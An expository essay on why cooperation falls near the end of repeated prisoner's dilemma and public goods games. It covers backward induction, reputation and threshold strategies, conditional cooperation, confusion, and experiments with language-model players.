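# Why cooperation falls late in repeated games: end-game strategy, learning, restarts and the deterioration of language-model agents

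## The games, and why a late fall in cooperation is ambiguous

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times. Economists and psychologists use these games to study cooperation, because people who expect to meet again have an added reason to treat each other well. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players, and the public goods game, which is played in a group. People usually cooperate less near a known end than at the start. So do some language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, which researchers now use as players. This fall is hard to interpret because several different processes can produce it.

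Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma began with the game itself in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The pair cooperated more than theory predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that the mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft about the experiment, doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also pointed out that a game with a fixed chance of ending differs from one with a known last move.

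### Payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With a common set of payoffs, one player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

The conventional letters for the payoffs are T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0). Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 point more if the other player defects, so it is always the better choice in a single round. But two defectors earn only 1 point each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, which is also less than they would earn from steady cooperation.

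The public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) used in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, including the player who gave it:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

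If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the other three earn 24 each. A player who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing earns 8. Each token contributed costs the giver a net 0.6 and is worth 1.6 to the group, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

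Two differences from the dilemma matter later. Contributions can fall gradually, whereas a player in the dilemma has to switch from cooperating to defecting. And a player can punish a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the members who did contribute.

### A known last round, or a chance of stopping

Suppose two players know that they will play the dilemma exactly ten times. Both defect in round 10 because no later round depends on what they do. In round 9, each can see that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each over the game, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each. *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the players need not know the exact length, as long as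 both know an upper limit from which the reasoning can start.

The argument is valid, but it asks a lot. Each player must be certain that the other reasons this way, certain that the other is certain of it, and must keep believing it even after several rounds of cooperation that contradict it. A little doubt changes the answer. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measure how much doubt is needed by comparing two simple strategies. One is always to defect. The other is grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, the totals are:

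| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Trying cooperation risks 1 point and may gain 16, so it is the better bet if the player thinks the chance of a grim-trigger partner is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. Playing grim trigger for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is better still, earning 32 points against a grim-trigger partner. A self-interested player with modest doubts about the partner would therefore cooperate early and defect late, without any change in motives during the game.

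Nash's other kind of game has no last round to reason back from. After each round play continues with probability δ (delta) and otherwise stops. Take a partner who plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects R in every round that takes place, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A player who defects at once gets T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

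R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying through by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, where a game lasts ten rounds on average, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible among self-interested players but does not guarantee it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round where the condition held and 14% where it did not. A stricter condition requires grim trigger to earn more than always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Cooperation was more common where the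 stricter condition held, but sometimes stayed low even there.

When δ is constant, players face the same expected future in every round, so a player in round 40 has as much to lose by defecting as a player in round 4. If cooperation still falls, the approach of the end cannot be the reason, provided the players believe what they were told. Each kind of game can therefore serve as a control for the other, and *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compares them for that purpose.

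Players can reason backward from the end of a game only if they know when it will end, and it is easy to overlook that a limit set in the experimenter's code doesn't give them this knowledge. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a dilemma with the same four payoffs in which language models cooperated at rates of 89 to 95% through round 15. The paper's first version compared these rates with the prediction of backward induction. Its second version withdrew the comparison because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

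### Two clocks, and two kinds of partner

A laboratory session often contains many repeated games. Embrey and colleagues had students play 20 or 30 in a row, each four or eight rounds long, and drew new pairs at random between games. "Late" can therefore mean late in a game or late in the session. A student in round 8 of the first game has reached the end of a game with hardly any experience. By round 1 of the thirtieth game, the same student has plenty of experience and a whole game still ahead.

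As players gain experience, cooperation can rise in the first round of a game and fall in the last. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation to defect, students' opening-round cooperation rose over the session to almost 90%, while their last-round cooperation fell. An average over all rounds mixes these two changes. Experience also changes how people respond to the horizon. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from their pooled data that raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases opening-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. A study in which each person plays only one game may therefore find that the horizon hardly matters, but that finding will hold only for beginners.

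The public goods game makes it harder to separate the effect of the approaching end from the effect of learning, because experimenters often run it only once, for ten rounds. The players are therefore learning as the end gets closer. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) contrasts two possible reasons that people free-ride more over time, strategic play and learning.

One way to separate these is to change who plays with whom. In a partners design, the same group stays together; in a strangers design, the experimenter forms new groups after every round. Andreoni and Croson (2008) compare experiments that ran both. Partners have a strategic reason to contribute early, since it may keep the others contributing. Strangers have almost no such reason, but they can still learn how the game works and be disappointed by what others give. The separation is imperfect because strangers can meet again. In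 Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, which randomly formed new groups of four in each of ten rounds, a player had a 72% chance of meeting a given participant again. However, the players were anonymous, so they could not recognise earlier group members to reward or punish them.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays by exchanging text with the experimenter's program. Before each round, the program sends the model a prompt with the rules, a record of the rounds so far and a request for a choice. The program then reads the choice from the model's reply, adds both players' moves to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round.

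Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models this way. The sample prompt for the dilemma calls the moves Option J and Option F so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" don't influence the answer. It gives the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the total number of rounds (ten) and the history of the first six. Both players cooperated in the first four rounds, and the other player defected in the next two. In round 7, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated and GPT-5 Nano defected.

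A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, do not change during play. Anything it learns about the game or its partner is held in its context, the text it can see when it chooses. If the experimenter starts a new game with an empty record, the player is identical to the one that began the first game. Unlike a person, a language model therefore keeps no experience from one game to the next unless somebody carries the old records over.

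The experimenter can also decide how much of the past a model sees. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let models play for up to 500 rounds and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. They varied the visible record from none to the last 80 rounds. The partners and strangers designs also have counterparts in experiments with language models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which models are told either that they will face the same opponent throughout or that their opponent will change from round to round. In the second case, the prompt leaves out any opponent's history.

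An ordinary run has no such controls. With every round, the prompt gets longer, the moves in it change, and, if the rules stated the number of rounds, fewer remain. A change in behaviour at round 25 could come from any of these.

### One curve, five explanations

Take an invented case. A hundred pairs of agents (language models acting as players) each play a dilemma of 30 rounds, and the prompt states the length. Up to round 20 about 85% of their choices are cooperative. The share is 75% in round 22, 55% in round 25, 30% in round 28 and 10% in round 30. At least five mechanisms could draw this curve:

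- Horizon reasoning: the agents work out from the payoffs and the stated length that cooperation has less and less future to protect, and defect once it no longer pays.
- A remembered ending: the models reproduce the late defection found in published accounts of such experiments, whether or not the payoffs in front of them reward it.
- Learning: as rounds accumulate in the context, the agents pick up that defection earns more and choose it more often.
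- Reaction to past play: the agents answer the defections already in the record with defections of their own.
- Coherence decay: over a long run the agents lose track of the rules, the record or their goal, as agents on other long tasks sometimes do, and their choices drift.

The first two are especially hard to tell apart, because in a dilemma with a known last round they lead to the same final move. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models Affonso tested, cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Affonso interprets this as strategic play, and it may well be. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that a model can recognise the type of game and retrieve a way of playing associated with it, without computing anything from the particular payoffs.

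A game in which the last move only sometimes matters can help show whether an agent is calculating or following a rule about last rounds. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a ten-round game in which a group must fill a common pool to a target. One of its models skipped the final contribution in 93% of cases when the others' fair shares were already enough, and in 93% of cases when its own contribution was needed. That looks much more like a rule about last rounds than a calculation. The invented dilemma doesn't allow this test, because defecting in round 30 has the higher payoff whatever happened earlier.

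The average also doesn't show how individual pairs behave. A hundred pairs that each switch to defection abruptly, some in round 22 and some in round 29, can produce the same smooth decline as a hundred pairs that all waver a little more each round. More than one mechanism can also operate in the same game. If one agent defects in round 24 because the end is near, its partner can react to that defection in round 25, and the record from then on looks the same whether or not the partner was counting the remaining rounds.

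## How people defect as a known end approaches

When people know which round is the last, they usually cooperate for much of the game and then stop near the end. Late in Embrey and colleagues' sessions, students playing the eight-round game with the milder temptation to defect cooperated at a high rate for four or five rounds, then cooperated less over the remaining three or four. Economists call this decline the end-game effect.

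The students plainly understood what a last round means, and many of them acted on it a few rounds early, but they did not carry the reasoning back to the start. Full backward induction implies defection from round 1, so it doesn't fit the pattern. Neither does indifference to the end, because people who cooperated out of habit, or simply because they liked cooperating, would have had no reason to stop in round 8.

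Some of the drop could come from pessimism. A player may defect in the last round because they expect their partner to defect, rather than because no future cooperation is left to protect. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate these motives, and both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

A little doubt about the partner can make early cooperation worthwhile, even when both players reason all the way back from the last round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved this for a game between two players, Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small chance, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Otherwise, Row is selfish and can choose any move.

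The proof sets the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is negative. Rescaling the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 this way gives a = 2 and b = −0.5. The number of rounds left, counting the current one, is n.

1. If it becomes common knowledge that Row is selfish, backward induction applies. Both players defect from then on and earn 0.
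2. A tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner who has just cooperated. If Row does so even once, Row is exposed as selfish and step 1 follows. The most Row can gain by it is a single payoff of a.
3. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. This earns n if Row plays tit-for-tat and b at worst if Row is selfish, so Column can expect at least qn + b. If Column defected in the previous round, it takes a round of cooperation to win Row back, and the minimum is q(n−1) + 2b.
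4. A selfish Row can imitate tit-for-tat. Someone who copies a partner's moves always finishes within a − b of the partner's total, so Row can expect at least q(n−1) + 3b − a.
5. Suppose Column has just cooperated. If Row cooperates too, Row gets at least b now and q(n−2) + 3b − a afterwards. If Row defects, Row gets at most a in total. Cooperating is therefore better whenever

n > (2a − 4b)/q + 2

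With a = 2, b = −0.5 and q = 10%, the right-hand side is 62. A selfish Row will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. Column learns nothing about Row during this time, because both types of Row behave identically. Kreps and colleagues show that Column cooperates until about the same point too, provided no other equilibrium would be better for both players.

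As Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives only a loose bound. In a ten-round game, it guarantees that Row cooperates in the first round only if q is above 75%. Play breaks down near the end in a complicated way that the proof does not describe exactly.

Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row will keep up the imitation in the hope of deceiving Column, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Column then does better by pretending to be deceived.

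The kind of doubt matters more. If only Column suspects that the other player enjoys mutual cooperation, and so has different payoffs in each round from the stated ones, both players defect throughout. If Row and Column each suspect this of the other, cooperation becomes possible, but there is also an equilibrium without lasting cooperation.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. But the model describes a single game with a fixed initial belief about the partner, whereas Embrey and colleagues found that people's beliefs change a good deal from one game to the next.

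### Threshold strategies

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how experience affects defection. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 of the session's first game and round 5.5 of its last. People seemed to be learning to cooperate for longer, the opposite of what backward induction implies. Other experimenters had seen players defect earlier as they gained experience.

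Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five experiments with 340 participants, and then ran their own. They found that people gradually settle on threshold strategies. A player with threshold k cooperates until round k, then defects for the rest of the game. If either player defects before round k, the threshold player defects in every round after that. A player who always defects has a threshold of 1, and in a ten-round game a player who never defects first has a threshold of 11.

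Beginners play more erratically. In the first game of Andreoni and Miller's sessions, only 29% of play fitted a threshold strategy, compared with 79% in the last. Across all the earlier experiments, the share rose from 52% to 79%.

The results conflict because two changes can move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. A player who intends to cooperate until round 5 may sometimes defect in round 2 in early games, out of confusion or curiosity. As these lapses disappear, the player's average first defection comes later even though the plan has not changed. Meanwhile, another player may start planning to defect earlier. The average over both players can rise or fall, depending on which change happens faster.

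Embrey and colleagues looked separately at pairs who had both cooperated in round 1. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation, these pairs first defected earlier, on average, as the session went on. The most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding round 1, became earlier by about one round every ten games. This shift toward earlier defection is called unravelling.

### Why the best reply is one round earlier

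Unravelling has a simple motive. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game lasts ten rounds, and a player has learned that the partner will defect from round 8. The player's possible totals are:

| Player first defects in | Rounds before the first defection by either | The round of that defection | Remaining rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 6 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 24 |
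| Round 7 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 26 |
| Round 8 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 24 |
| Round 9 or later | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 23 |

Against a partner who will start defecting in round 8, it is best to start defecting in round 7. This earns the temptation payoff once and gives up no cooperation that the partner would have offered later. Starting in round 6 earns the same temptation payoff but loses a round of mutual cooperation. In general, if the partner will start defecting in any round k after the first, the best reply is to start in round k−1.

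If everyone learns this, thresholds fall from 8 to 7, then to 6, and so on. Players can reach the backward-induction result by repeatedly adjusting to what they have seen, without reasoning through the whole game.

Differences between players can lead people to defect later. Someone who defects from round 5 and keeps meeting partners who would have cooperated until round 9 has a reason to wait longer. Players may also have little incentive to adjust. Embrey and colleagues estimated that in their most cooperative condition, the best threshold fell from 7 or 8 in the first game to 5 or 6 in the last. Many students used later thresholds but lost little by doing so.

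### How payoffs and length change the pattern

Embrey and colleagues' own experiment had four conditions, combining two sets of payoffs with two game lengths. In every condition, each player got 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5. Each student played in only one condition.

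The table below gives the results for games 1–15 and 16–30. The second column, the belief needed for cooperation, shows how likely a player must think it is that their partner plays grim trigger before trying cooperation has a higher expected payoff than defecting. In the earlier ten-round example, this was 1 in 17.

| Condition | Belief needed | First-round cooperation, early → late games | Last-round cooperation, early → late games |
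|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

In the difficult four-round game, players gain nothing by starting with grim trigger, because cooperating throughout and always defecting both earn 204 points against a grim-trigger partner. Cooperation was rare in this game, as these payoffs would suggest.

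The two middle rows are a test of a common explanation for why people cooperate more in longer games, that reasoning back through eight rounds is harder than through four. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating requires exactly the same confidence in the other player in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, first-round cooperation should have been higher in the longer game, but the rates did not differ significantly in either half of the session. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because it raises the possible gain from cooperating, while the possible loss from trusting a defector stays the same.

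Thirty games were too few to show where unravelling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated much longer sessions. In the easy eight-round game, simulated players still cooperated in more than 80% of first rounds after 1,000 games, but in only 20% of fourth rounds and 1% of eighth rounds. Cooperation was still slowly declining at that point. In the other three conditions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

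The payoffs accounted for most of this difference. When Embrey and colleagues gave the difficult payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative players made unravelling only somewhat faster. Embrey and colleagues could not rule out that cooperation would eventually settle above zero.

### Four hundred games

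In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested how people play over the long run. They recruited 113 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and had them play on twenty consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Each day consisted of 20 games of ten rounds, with a new, anonymous partner for each game. The analysis covers the 94 people who completed at least 18 days, each of whom played up to 400 games.

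Cooperation seemed to unravel in the first week. It fell from day to day in rounds 9 and 10, while the few players who had defected at the start of games mostly stopped doing so. After about day 7, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from one day to the next and remained stable for the rest of the experiment. The overall rate of cooperation never dropped below 84%.

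Mao and colleagues trace this stability to a large minority whom they call resilient cooperators. From day 7 onwards, 36 of the 94 participants cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games. From the second day on, they earned significantly less than the others. In a survey after the experiment, 38 people said they had deliberately refused to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 identified from their choices.

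Their presence changes the best time for everyone else to defect. In the ten-round example above, suppose that 60% of partners defect from round 8 and 40% never defect first. A player who defects from round 7 earns 26 points against either kind. A player who waits until round 10 earns 23 against those who defect from round 8 and 32 against those who never defect first, which averages 26.6. Waiting is now slightly better, so a selfish player has no reason to keep moving defection earlier.

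Mao and colleagues simulated this process with learning players who choose whichever threshold they expect to earn them more. Without resilient cooperators, cooperation among these players unravelled to round 1. When 40% of the population were resilient cooperators, the most common threshold among the others was round 9, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. It took about 10% resilient cooperators to prevent complete unravelling.

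The experiment is strong evidence that experience need not eventually drive cooperation to zero. The simulation is weaker evidence that cooperation would last indefinitely, because its resilient cooperators can never change strategy, and some real participants did. One described starting out cooperative, being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then starting to defect in round 10, later in round 9 and finally in round 8. A single day of play would have made the cooperative minority look larger than it was.

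Conditions also favoured cooperation. With Mao and colleagues' payoffs, trying cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is above 11%, a lower threshold than in any of the four conditions Embrey and colleagues ran. Each session had fewer than 60 people, so participants could work out that they would meet the same partners again, though they wouldn't recognise them. Part of each day's decline also disappeared overnight, which the simulation did not reproduce. With payoffs less favourable to cooperation, there might be too few resilient cooperators to stop the unravelling.

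### Fixed and random endings

Dal Bó used random endings as the control for fixed ones in an experiment with 390 students. Some games lasted exactly four rounds. Others had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, and so also lasted four rounds on average. Once the students had played three games of one type, their cooperation in the fixed game fell from 35% in round 1 to 11% in round 4, about the same as in games played only once. Under the random ending, cooperation fell from 46% to 35% over the same four rounds.

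Cooperation therefore fell even without a known end, reaching about 25% in round 7 before partly recovering. Dal Bó attributes the early decline partly to players punishing defections, and the recovery to some of those punishments ending. The effect of a known end is the additional fall in the fixed games, which grew with each round.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant differences in cooperation over the first 22 rounds between pairs given different rules for when a prisoner's dilemma would end. They told some pairs that the game would last 22 rounds and others only that it would last at least 22. Two more groups knew that after round 22 the game would continue with a chance of either 1 in 6 or 5 in 6. Cooperation was 42% with the known end, 51% with the unknown one, and 60% and 61% with the random ones. With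 ten pairs in each group, the test could have missed a substantial effect.

But in rounds 20 to 22 cooperation dropped significantly only among the pairs who knew which round would be the last. Players who faced a 5 in 6 chance that round 22 would be the last did not show a comparable drop. People seem to respond much more strongly to a certain end than to a very likely one.

Experiments with public goods games have also produced mixed results. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) review two earlier comparisons of fixed and random endings, by Tan and Wei (2014) and by Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017). Neither found a significant overall difference. Tan and Wei did see contributions drop steeply in the last rounds of the fixed games but not the random ones, an effect that an average over all rounds can easily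 hide.

Anderson and colleagues' own experiment is especially useful because they moved the announced end. They put 180 students into fixed groups of four and gave each student five tokens a round. A third of the groups knew that they would play six rounds and another third that they would play eleven. For the rest, the roll of a die decided after each round whether to continue, with a 5 in 6 chance that they would. Average contributions, in tokens, were:

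| Ending | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 9 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 rounds | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | – | – |
| After 11 rounds | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Random | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The cleanest comparison is in round 6, when students in both fixed conditions had played the same game for the same number of rounds. Those who knew it was the last round contributed about half as much as those who expected five more, a difference that experience alone cannot explain.

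A reaction to falling contributions cannot fully explain it either. After allowing for what the student and the rest of the group contributed in the previous round, Anderson and colleagues estimated that contributions were still 0.9 tokens lower in the last round than in round 2 of the six-round game, and 1.3 tokens lower in the eleven-round game. The figures for late rounds under the random ending are less reliable, because only three groups were still playing in round 11. Students in this condition also contributed less in round 5, possibly because they expected the game to last about six rounds.

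Cooperation can fall with experience even when the game has no known end, so a decline over a session does not by itself show unravelling. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007), students played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Where the payoffs and the chance of continuing were too low to support cooperation between selfish players, first-round cooperation fell from 29% early in the session to about 6% after more than a hundred rounds. In the most favourable condition, first-round cooperation rose from 57% in the first game and averaged 85% over all games.

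In unravelling, cooperation disappears from the last round first and then from the rounds before it, often while the first round stays cooperative. Researchers can test for end-game strategy in people by moving the announced last round and seeing whether the drop in cooperation moves with it. They can then have the same people play again and see whether those who begin by cooperating defect a little earlier each time, at least until the cooperators among them make it worthwhile to delay defecting.

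## Why contributions decline round by round

In a public goods game, contributions usually start to fall well before the last round. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), Burton-Chellew and West combined results from 237 games with 17,940 players. On average, players contributed 49% of their tokens in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

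End-game strategy cannot explain most of the decline. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) put subjects in new groups of five every round (a strangers design), and contributions still fell from 56% in round 1 to 48% in round 5 and 27% in round 10.

Economists have two main explanations. One is that many people are confused at first and do not see that keeping a token always earns them more than contributing it. They contribute less as they learn this. The other is conditional cooperation, which means that people are willing to contribute if others do, but give a little less than they expect from the others. Contributions then fall short of what everyone expected, so people lower their expectations and give less again. Either process would produce a gradual decline from the early rounds, even if nobody was counting the rounds left.

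### Measuring preferences and beliefs separately

Fischbacher and Gächter gave 140 students in Zurich two tasks. In one, the students filled in a table stating how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. They did this only once, and their answers could cost them money because in each group one randomly chosen member's table decided that member's contribution, given what the other three had chosen. In the other task, they played the ten-round game with changing groups. Each round they also guessed the others' average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

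The table shows how much a student prefers to contribute for each average contribution by the others, and the guess shows what average the student expects. Together they predict the student's contribution. If a student's table lists 6 tokens for an average of 10, and the student expects an average of 10 in round 3, the predicted contribution for round 3 is 6.

According to the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, while 23% would contribute nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% matched rising contributions up to a point and then gave less, and the remaining 10% fitted none of these patterns. The average table was roughly

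contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × others' average

so a typical student who expected 10 tokens from the others would give about 5. In the repeated game, students gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to encourage the others.

Beliefs followed a simple pattern too:

belief now = 0.12 + 0.42 × others' last contribution + 0.57 × previous belief

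The two weights add up to almost 1, so a student who expected 8 tokens and saw 8 would expect about 8 again. Students lowered their expectations when others contributed less than they had expected, but not merely because time had passed.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the sessions to see how much preferences and beliefs each contributed to the decline. Simulated players who gave exactly what they expected from others kept contributing about 8 tokens for all ten rounds, even though they updated their beliefs as the real students had. When the players followed the students' actual tables instead, contributions declined. The simulated decline closely matched the real one if beliefs adjusted at the estimated speed, but was too fast if players expected others to repeat the last round's contributions. The decline therefore came from people giving less than they expected of others, and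 the gradual change in their beliefs slowed it.

Free riders had surprisingly little effect on the decline. Simulated contributions fell almost as much when every player had the same average contribution table, although they levelled off towards the end and real players' contributions did not.

### Five rounds by hand

In a small example, four players each have 20 tokens and contribute 10 in the first round. In every later round, each contributes 0.8 times the group's average from the round before. The table gives the average contribution under this rule and two variations.

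| Round | Everyone follows the rule | Beliefs adjust halfway | One player never contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Where beliefs adjust halfway, players contribute 0.8 times what they expect. They first expect 12.5 tokens, and after each round they move their expectation halfway towards what they saw. In the last column, three players follow the original rule and the fourth keeps everything.

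If players matched the average exactly, using 1 instead of 0.8, they would contribute 10 tokens forever. With 0.8, contributions shrink towards zero although nobody wants to free-ride. The drops get smaller, from 2 tokens after round 1 to about 1 token after round 4, whereas an end-game effect produces the largest drops near the end.

### How much of the cooperation is error?

In the usual game, contributing nothing always earns a player the most, so a player can only err by giving too much, which looks the same as generosity. Andreoni tried to separate the two by removing the reasons to be generous.

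The experiment had three conditions with 40 people each. One was a normal public goods game. In another, Andreoni paid players according to how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but cooperation could no longer make the group richer, so Andreoni counted any contribution as confusion. In a third condition players saw their rank but received their normal earnings, in case the information itself affected them. The average contributions, as a percentage of tokens, were:

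| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 56 | 48 | 27 | 44 |
| Normal pay, rank shown | 46 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Pay by rank | 33 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Andreoni also counted how many people contributed anything at all. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least 33% of the cooperation in the normal game and kindness for at least 43%. The rest could have been either. Confusion fell quickly, from 81% of cooperation in round 1 to 27% in round 5, while the share due to kindness rose from 31% to 60%. Andreoni concluded that people who came to understand the game tried to cooperate, then gave up when others did not respond. The later decline would come from "frustrated attempts at kindness" rather than learning.

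The evidence for that conclusion is weakest in the later rounds, where it matters most. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban point out that about 38% of the cooperation in rounds 6 to 10 could have been either kindness or confusion. To separate the two more directly, they had 20 people play in ordinary groups of four and 32 others each play with three computers. Those 32 knew their partners were computers, and learned before each choice how much the computers would contribute. Their choices could not change that amount or help another player.

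In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, people contributed 53% of their tokens when grouped with humans and 29% when grouped with computers, which suggests that confusion accounted for about 54% of ordinary contributions. Contributions fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with humans. They inferred that falling confusion could explain the entire decline.

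This inference assumes that people were equally confused in both conditions. If they were, contributions from social motives must have more than doubled during the game, from 16% of tokens (62 minus 46) to 37% (51 minus 14). It seems at least as likely that people learned faster with computers, where the incentives were plainer. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that their design may understate confusion among people playing with humans. The study also had only five human groups, and their contributions fell unusually slowly.

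Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, let players err by giving too little as well as too much. In each round, each of 48 students in Barcelona received nine tokens and a new private value, between 1 and 20 points, for each token kept. A contributed token earned every member of the group 6 points in some games and 10 in others. A student who could keep a token for 4 points or contribute it for 6 would earn more by contributing, so keeping it would be a mistake even for a selfish student.

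The students' choices as a whole best fitted a selfish rule of contributing a token when that earned them more and keeping it otherwise. Some individuals were generous and about as many were spiteful. Students made fewer errors over time, but average contributions hardly changed, from 3.58 tokens in rounds 1 to 5 to 3.59 in rounds 6 to 10. When Palfrey and Prisbrey left out the choices where contributing earned more, they found a large decline. This evidence suggests that contributions fall in the usual game, where the only possible mistake is to contribute, because players make fewer mistakes as they play.

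One objection is that when token values are private, conditional cooperators cannot tell whether a contribution is generous or merely profitable. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, tested this by revealing everyone's values, and contributions did not rise. In another session they gave everyone the same fixed value, as in the usual game, and contributions again started high and fell steeply. They could not fully explain why varying the values made such a difference.

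### What a payoff learner does

A simple reinforcement learner doesn't need to understand the game. It raises or lowers its contribution, then continues in the same direction if its earnings rise and reverses direction if they fall.

Suppose such a learner contributes 10 tokens in a group of four while the others contribute 30 in total. With a return of 0.4 per token, it earns 26. If it then gives 8 and the others still give 30, it earns 27.2 and keeps lowering its contribution. But if the others have dropped to 24, it earns only 24.8 and wrongly concludes that giving less was a mistake.

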